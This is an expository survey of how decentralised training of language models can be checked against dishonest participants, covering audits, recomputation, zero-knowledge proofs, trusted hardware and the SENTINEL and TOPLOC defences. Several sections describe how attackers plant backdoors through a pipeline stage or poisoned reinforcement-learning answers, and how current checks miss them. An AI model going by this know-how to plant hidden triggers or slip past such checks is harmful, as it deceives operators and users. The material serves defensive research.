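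In each step, participants compute their gradients, split them into parts and publish a hash of each part. Each participant then combines one part of everyone's gradients using centred clipping, which limits the damage an attacker can do before an audit. The participants then jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control, and use it to choose one or more validators and a target for each. A validator repeats its target's calculation instead of computing a gradient of its own. If the validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation, and the group expels either the cheat or the false accuser.

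A participant could also falsify the part it was supposed to combine. The system detects this using a property of centred clipping. If the server repeats the rule until the result $v$ stops changing, the clipped differences from $v$ add up to zero. In the earlier example with seven participants, two attackers sent 50 and the clipping limit was 0.2. The clipped differences cancel at the correct result, 1.1125. If the participant in charge reported 1.0 instead, the clipped differences would add up to 0.45. Exchanging all the differences for a large model would take too much data, so participants measure them along one random direction, which they learn only after the results are fixed, and publish a single number each.

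The convergence proof assumes a fixed group of attackers who make up less than half of the participants. Every false gradient carries some risk of expulsion, so the attackers can submit only a limited number on average. Training to a sufficiently accurate solution therefore takes about as many steps as it would without attackers.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the group expelled them. With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Recovering from that attack required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Centred clipping without audits and the two medians failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, the audited system's final accuracy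 was at most 0.6% lower than with plain averaging.

The group usually expelled all seven attackers within 150 steps. This is plausible because an honest validator would check an attacker about once every four steps at first. If the group picks each validator and target at random, expelling all seven should take 37 steps on average.

They also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines, again with seven attackers. The model recovered in much less time than retraining from scratch would have taken. The researchers left out two of the subtler attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*, because these were hard to run efficiently on separate machines. These experiments all measured accuracy or loss, so they would not have revealed a backdoor planted before the attackers were expelled.

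### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing hashes only works if two honest machines get exactly the same numbers, which they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

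A graphics processor divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor divide it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia processor with the same data order and random numbers. Each type gave identical results every time, but the results differed between types, and the differences grew during training.

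One response is to tolerate small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers regularly save the model's parameters and record which examples they used between saves. A verifier repeats some of these stretches of training and accepts the record if its results are close enough. To save work, it checks only the stretches where the parameters changed most in each pass through the data, because genuine training tends to move in small steps. Jia and colleagues intended the method for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking untrusted participants in distributed training.

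They argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, forged records that passed verification using less computation than training. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn. Several researchers worked on both papers, which makes the negative result more convincing.

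### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A much stricter test is possible when different machines compute exactly the same results. In the system of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects a trainer asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each save hashes of the model at regular intervals and combine them in a Merkle tree, a structure whose top hash depends on all the hashes below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the saved models. If not, they search for the first difference by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved models. A judge then only has to repeat the training between two consecutive saves to see who is wrong.

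To make the machines agree, Srivastava and colleagues calculate with extra digits and round the result of each layer. This removes most differences but not all. If one machine gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So when a value is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

With this method, the three types of processor produced identical models for a 23-million-parameter image classifier and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding record for GPT-2 was about 20 MB per step, but the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions. A dishonest trainer might falsify some of them, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let it choose among a few similar models, not insert a backdoor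 of its own design. They leave a full analysis of this risk to future work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power determines which is wrong. The client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest, even if all the others collude.

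Suppose a job has 8,000 steps and both providers publish hashes at 20 evenly spaced points. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers rerun those steps and publish 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. They then rerun those 20 with a hash after each one to find the step where they diverged. In total, they redo a little over 5% of the training. Next, they publish hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee looks for the first operation on which they disagree. The hashes alone may be enough to settle the dispute, for example if one provider used the wrong input. Otherwise the referee repeats that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

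Arun and colleagues handle rounding with a software library that makes every processor add numbers in the same order, so nobody has to store rounding decisions. The fixed order uses the hardware less efficiently. Training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. Fine-tuning an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer.

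They criticise the rounding-record method because nothing guarantees that every discrepancy stays within the extra digits. They also say fixing the order suits the low-precision numbers common in modern training, but the library they tested supported only 32-bit numbers and one processor per provider. At that precision, the parameters of Covenant-72B alone take up 288 GB, more than the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. Both systems would have to support several processors before they could check a participant in such a run.

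Duplicating every job would also at least double the computation. An open run could instead duplicate a random 10% of jobs and use the dispute procedure only when results differ, but it would again catch a single bad job only 10% of the time.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a participant trained correctly without anyone repeating the work or seeing the data, but such a proof is hard to create. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model, because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves the training of an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch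 of 16 images.

Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves. At that rate, proving one participant's 20 minutes of training in Covenant-72B would take the same hardware at least 139 days.

Fine-tuning a small adapter is easier to prove because most of the model stays fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes such a design, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. The latter's proof relies on simplified arithmetic and covers only changes to the adapter, so these times give little indication of how much computation proving pretraining would take.

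Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so they prove only the result of a test on the finished model. The trainer commits to the parameters before an auditor chooses some text, then proves how well the committed model predicts that text. This prevents the trainer from swapping models or tuning one to the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The method has the same weakness as Gauntlet's loss test, because an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the text.

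Using trusted hardware takes much less computation. Trusted execution environments, which Google is testing for Gboard, also exist for graphics processors. A coordinator could accept updates only from machines whose hardware has signed a record showing that the approved training program was loaded. If the protection works, the owner can switch the machine off but can't alter the calculation.

Until recently, using protected processors made training much slower. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four of them took 8.7 times as long on average as training without the protection, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. The processors had to encrypt and check every message they exchanged. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the GPT-2 figure to about 3 times.

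In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight B200s, for models of 41 and 43 billion parameters. Participants in Covenant-72B were expected to have at least that much hardware. If the slowdown were the same for a 72-billion-parameter model, 20 minutes of training would take about 22 or 23 minutes. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, and their study did not measure security.

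The table compares the methods that check the training itself. Verde's cost is for each provider.

| Method | Cost | Largest model tested | What the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding records (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus an audit | 117 million parameters | at least one honest auditor |
| Verde | 1.7–4.7 times the training time for a 1-billion-parameter model | 1 billion (training), 8 billion (adapter) | at least one honest provider, and the referee |
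| Zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | 15–22 minutes per step | about 10 million | the cryptography |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | 1.10–1.13 times the training time | 43 billion | the chips and their makers |

Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods whose overhead looks acceptable for a run like Covenant-72B today, but its failure is also the most worrying. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from even one processor, because the attacker could then vouch for any software. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and so does Nvidia's own threat model. In an open run, a potential attacker owns the machine and can work on it in private for as long as they like. Recomputing a random sample of the protected work would give the coordinator another chance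 to notice a compromised processor.

### Combining audits with forgetting

In the earlier experiment by Seddik and colleagues, honest training alone did not remove a backdoor when half of the trainers were malicious. Their July 2026 paper adds random audits and penalties. The model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step, checks 10% of the steps, and cuts a trainer's chance of selection by 20% whenever an audit catches a malicious update.

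They model training as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The states count how many malicious steps the attackers have completed toward planting a backdoor and, once it is in place, how many honest steps in a row have worked against it. Suppose the backdoor needs two malicious steps and half of the trainers are malicious. In the version that favours attackers, honest steps don't undo partial progress, and planting the backdoor takes four steps on average. In the opposite version, one honest step erases any partial progress, and the average is six.

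According to the proof, the defence works because each detected attack lowers the malicious trainers' chance of selection. If they keep attacking, that chance approaches zero, and so the backdoor's chance of survival does too.

In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, run for 10,000 steps, audits cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 7.2% without lowering ordinary accuracy, and added less than 3% to the running time. However, the audits were simulated, on the assumption that they have a 90% detection rate and take 30% of a training step. Both figures came from the researchers' earlier work on another method.

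The stated penalties don't seem to fully explain a result this good. With these settings, malicious trainers should still get about 23% of the turns after 10,000 steps. At that share, by the paper's formula, it would take more than 3,000 steps on average to get the 28 honest steps in a row that remove the backdoor, and attackers would soon plant it again. The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a single malicious step fully restores a weakened backdoor. Either way, a proof about what happens eventually gives little assurance about a run of fixed length.

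It is also unclear how well the defence would work with averaging. When trainers take turns, random selection sometimes produces a long series of honest steps. In an averaged run with 20 participants, one attacker can take part in every round, so there may never be a fully honest round, although the attacker has only a twentieth of the weight. The defence still requires that attackers not know when training will end.

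### Correct work on bad data

A successful check shows that a participant ran the prescribed program on the prescribed data, but not that the data were clean. If a public dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, an honest participant and an honest auditor will both train on them and get the same result. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. Akgül and colleagues tie their proofs to a fixed dataset and to rules about how much of each source the trainer may use, but a document can satisfy the rules and still contain a trigger.

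Recomputation also removes the freedom Gauntlet gives participants to improve their updates with extra data. An exact check would reject such an update just as it would reject one trained on extra data to plant a backdoor. An organiser could let participants declare extra data before they train, but would then have to decide whether the data were safe.

For a keyboard model, the auditor would need the user's private text to repeat the training. Proofs or trusted hardware could verify the training without revealing that text, and either would stop an attacker from submitting arbitrary numbers. This would make attacks harder, because in experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, planting a backdoor through data alone took at least twenty times as many participants as submitting manipulated updates. But someone who types the same false sentence into an unmodified phone a thousand times a day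 would still pass, because the phone would be training correctly.

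## What if participants contribute layers or generated text instead of whole-model updates?

In the runs described so far, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Covenant-72B's 144 GB of parameters would fill six consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. Pipeline parallelism lets people with smaller machines take part. The organiser splits the model into stages of a few consecutive layers and gives each participant one stage. The participant receives intermediate values, called activations, from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes the results on. After the last stage computes the error, gradients travel back through the stages, and each participant uses them to adjust its own layers.

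In shared reinforcement learning, participants submit generated text instead of whole-model updates. Whether participants contribute text or layers, a dishonest one can do harm without submitting a false update, so aggregation rules offer much less protection.

### How one false value spreads

Suppose three participants each run one stage of a model. The first doubles its input, the second adds 1 and the third multiplies by 10, so an input of 3 becomes 6, then 7, then 70. If the second participant sends −7 instead of 7, the third outputs −70. The third participant has done its work correctly, but its gradient will adjust its stage to correct an error introduced by the second.

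*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single malicious stage could stop a language model from converging. It also explained why defences from federated learning don't work here. A median requires comparable values, but participants at different stages hold different parameters. Copies of the same stage produce activations of the same shape, but from different text, so the median of the activations for a recipe and a court ruling would represent neither.

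Averaging still happens between copies of the same layers. An operator could use a trimmed mean or Krum there, which would help against a participant who submits false parameters, but much less against one who sends false activations. Suppose each stage has 16 copies, a training step covers 2,048 passages, and one participant at stage 2 is malicious. About 128 passages go through that participant. If the system then sends them to whichever stage 3 participants are free, each of the 16 gets about eight. All the stage 3 updates are then slightly wrong, so taking their median can't recover a clean one.

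More stages make this worse. If there are five stages with 16 copies each, and one copy of each stage is an attacker, attackers make up 6% of the participants, but 28% of passages go through at least one.

### SENTINEL

Lu and colleagues' defence detects every such attack, but it has half of the participants repeat the other half's work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a cheaper method, developed at the company Pluralis. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and compare each signal with a running average of earlier ones. For activations $h_{r,t}$ from the $d$ copies of a stage at step $t$, the average is

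$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_{r,t}$$

with $\beta=0.9$. Gradients have a separate average with $\beta=0.8$.

Honest signals also differ from the average, because they come from different text, but the size of the difference is fairly stable. The verifier measures it in four ways, including the average gap between matching entries and the share of entries with the opposite sign. For each measure, it keeps a record of recent honest distances, with quartiles $q_1$ and $q_3$ and median $q_2$. A new distance $\Gamma$ counts as a violation if

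$$|\Gamma-q_2|\ge k\,(q_3-q_1)$$

Suppose the median distance is 1.0 and the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1. With $k=1.5$, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. It adjusts $k$ during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

Five violations lead to a ban, although 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation from the count. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. The verifier also warns the verifiers at later stages, so that they don't blame honest participants who received a corrupted value.

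The verifiers do no training, so they can run on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that running a verifier costs about an eighth as much per hour as running a participant's machine.

### How well does it detect attacks?

The main tests used a 600-million-parameter language model with 128 participants, a quarter of them malicious. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of banned participants who were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious participants who were banned). Dolatabadi and colleagues describe their scores as consistently above 90% in one place and above 85% in another. Scores were above 90% for 11 of the 12 attacks on activations, but for only five of the 12 on gradients.

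SENTINEL missed four of the gradient attacks completely. These did less harm than most of the others, raising the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, while the worst attack with no defense raised it to 11.8. Even so, perplexity is about 19% higher at a loss of 3.99 than at 3.82.

Scores were also lower when attackers used a mixture of methods. The first row below covers attacks on activations and gradients, and the others cover activations only.

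| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss under attack, with SENTINEL | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-4, 0.4 billion | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3, 4 billion | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

When 176 participants trained the largest model, SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers, but the final loss was still close to normal. In a separate test with 256 participants, it caught only about a quarter of the attackers who added random noise.

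### What SENTINEL assumes

SENTINEL requires honest verifiers, honest participants at the first and last stages, and a warm-up period without attackers, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most tests. An organiser can meet these conditions by supplying the machines, but this makes the run more centralised.

The defence also needs an honest majority at every stage, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. In the main tests, exactly two of the eight copies of each stage were malicious, but random assignment would spread attackers less evenly. If a quarter of 128 participants were malicious and the organiser assigned everyone at random to 16 stages of eight, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate, but it gives no guarantee at 99% confidence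 for stages this small. Having more participants per stage would make an honest majority at every stage much more likely.

Coordinated attacks are another weakness of SENTINEL. Its detection remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious participants attacked at the same time, but beyond that, false alarms rose significantly. It did catch every attacker in a test where the attackers knew how it worked and tried to imitate its running average.

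SENTINEL doesn't check the averaging between copies of a stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan, and training still worked with three malicious participants among eight copies. This shows that the methods are compatible, but not that the averaging was secure, because with three attackers Krum's guarantee requires at least nine participants and Bulyan's at least 15.

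### IOTA's audits

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline system for the Bittensor network that checks participants' work by recomputing it. Validators pick a participant at random, repeat its work for a period and compare the results. Participants don't know when a validator is watching. Their pay depends on how many backward passes they complete, and each score expires after a fixed time.

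IOTA's checks require more computation than SENTINEL's because a validator needs about as much computing power as the participant it checks. But they are also much stricter than checking whether a result resembles an average, because they compare each result with what the participant should have computed from the same input.

The comparison is not exact, however, because IOTA uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. On its own, this check would accept a vector with twice the correct length. Tampering between audits is a more serious risk. Participants who hold the same layers regularly merge their parameters, and validators copy a participant's state before an audit begins. If a false contribution enters the merge before the audit starts, the validator would probably reproduce its effects without detecting a problem.

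Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, which estimates each participant's contribution by comparing the losses of different routes through the pipeline. They left it out of the first release.

### What Pluralis's public runs report

Pluralis has organised three public pipeline runs. The first, Node0-7.5B, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards in 2025. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, warns that participants might send random gradients because these take less computation to produce than real ones. Node0 guarded against this by checking that participants were running the official code, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification.

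The second run, Pluralis-8B, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Pluralis kept the first and last stages and let outsiders hold only the five middle ones. An admission service checked each newcomer's software, chose its stage and gave it a signed credential that expired unless renewed. The service lets the operator exclude a known offender and stops attackers from gathering at a stage of their choice.

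Admission checks can't establish what a machine does once it is admitted. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no direct way to confirm that a participant is doing its work. Pluralis supplied only four of the roughly 16 copies of each middle stage, so an honest majority depended on the outside participants.

Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, but they included the outsiders' parameters along with their own. They took a plain average, weighted by each participant's own count of the samples it had processed. A newcomer usually spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before its parameters were included in the average. This delay resembles Gorbunov and colleagues' probation period, but it was meant to refresh outdated parameters, not to test honesty.

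The run's final loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues attribute its visible disturbances to departures and probable network faults, but they can't say much about attempted cheating. Fewer than 0.5% of the 3.3 million rejected join requests fell into a category that included modified software, and that category also covered outdated software and unreachable machines.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a third run, a 13-billion-parameter systems test in September 2026. Participants passed activations directly to one another instead of through central machines called trainers. SENTINEL's verifiers were designed to run on those trainers, so a system without trainers has to run the checks somewhere else.

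### A backdoor from one middle stage

All the attacks in SENTINEL's tests were meant to disrupt training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied a participant trying to plant a backdoor instead. The participant held one middle stage of a 1-billion-parameter model while others fine-tuned the other three stages on financial conversations. It knew the starting model and which layers it held, but it couldn't see the training text or change the other stages.

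When a harmful request contained the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. Validation loss hardly changed, so an operator watching it would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

This weakens the main argument for tests tuned to catch disruption. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the attacks SENTINEL missed did limited damage, but they measured damage by validation loss, which a backdoor may barely change. Their convergence theorem has the same limitation, and they state that backdoors are outside the paper's scope. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work, so it is unclear whether SENTINEL would detect their attack. Exact recomputation, as in Verde, looks more promising because it doesn't depend on the participant's goal.

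The experiment favoured the attacker by using a single pipeline, so no honest copies of the malicious stage could dilute the changes. In Pluralis-8B, an outsider held an eighth of the model's layers, compared with a quarter in the experiment, and about 15 other machines held the same layers.

### When participants submit text

Reinforcement learning improves a trained model by rewarding good answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model answers the same question several times, and a simple program scores each answer, for instance by checking the final number. Each answer then gets an advantage

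$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If three of 12 answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Participants who contribute generated text exchange only that text, which is easy to send over the internet. Each participant can train its own copy of the model on everyone's answers. But a correct answer gets full reward even if it contains something unwanted, so training reinforces the unwanted content too.

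*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers GRPO essentially immune to poisoned preference labels when one trusted party runs it, because it uses no outside labels. That protection doesn't apply when strangers write the answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested four attacks on 1.5-billion-parameter models, with one malicious participant among four. The table shows how often honest participants' models picked up the malicious behaviour during 100 rounds of training, and whether two defences helped.

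| Planted behaviour | Without a defence | Word-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | almost 100% | stopped | stopped |
| False arithmetic (2 + 2 = 5) | about 90% | not stopped | not stopped at first, but models unlearned it after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads an attacker's library | over 50% | stopped | stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | not stopped | not stopped |

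When all participants answer the same questions, honest answers dilute the malicious ones, and the attack failed when the malicious share was very small. The attacker's share of the answers matters less when participants choose their own questions, because the attacker then writes every answer in a group.

The first defence works when all participants have the same model. Each participant runs the submitted answers through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 the model ranked most likely at that point. False arithmetic can pass because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =".

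The second defence uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer and gives no reward to those it considers malicious. In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4% of malicious answers but rejected about a quarter of good honest ones. A 32-billion-parameter judge rejected only 4% of the honest answers but accepted 37% of the malicious answers containing the irrelevant phrase. None of the attackers tried to get around a defence, so these results are probably optimistic. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker could write answers designed to mislead the judge.

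In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using answers from untrusted participants, which it checked with a method called TOPLOC. The participant sends a compact fingerprint of the activations the model produced while generating the answer. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. This is faster than generating the text again because the validator can process all the words at once.

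TOPLOC works well for catching a participant who saves money by using a smaller or altered model. A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence that the correct model wrote the text, since someone could prepare an answer elsewhere and run it through that model. A check on word probabilities would catch many such answers, but it too could miss false arithmetic.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter check, which they did not build. If all participants use the same model, a public random seed and software that gives identical results on every machine, anyone can regenerate an answer and reject it if a single word differs. Assigning the seed in advance should also stop the attack with long answers, in which the attacker could choose which of the model's genuine outputs to submit.
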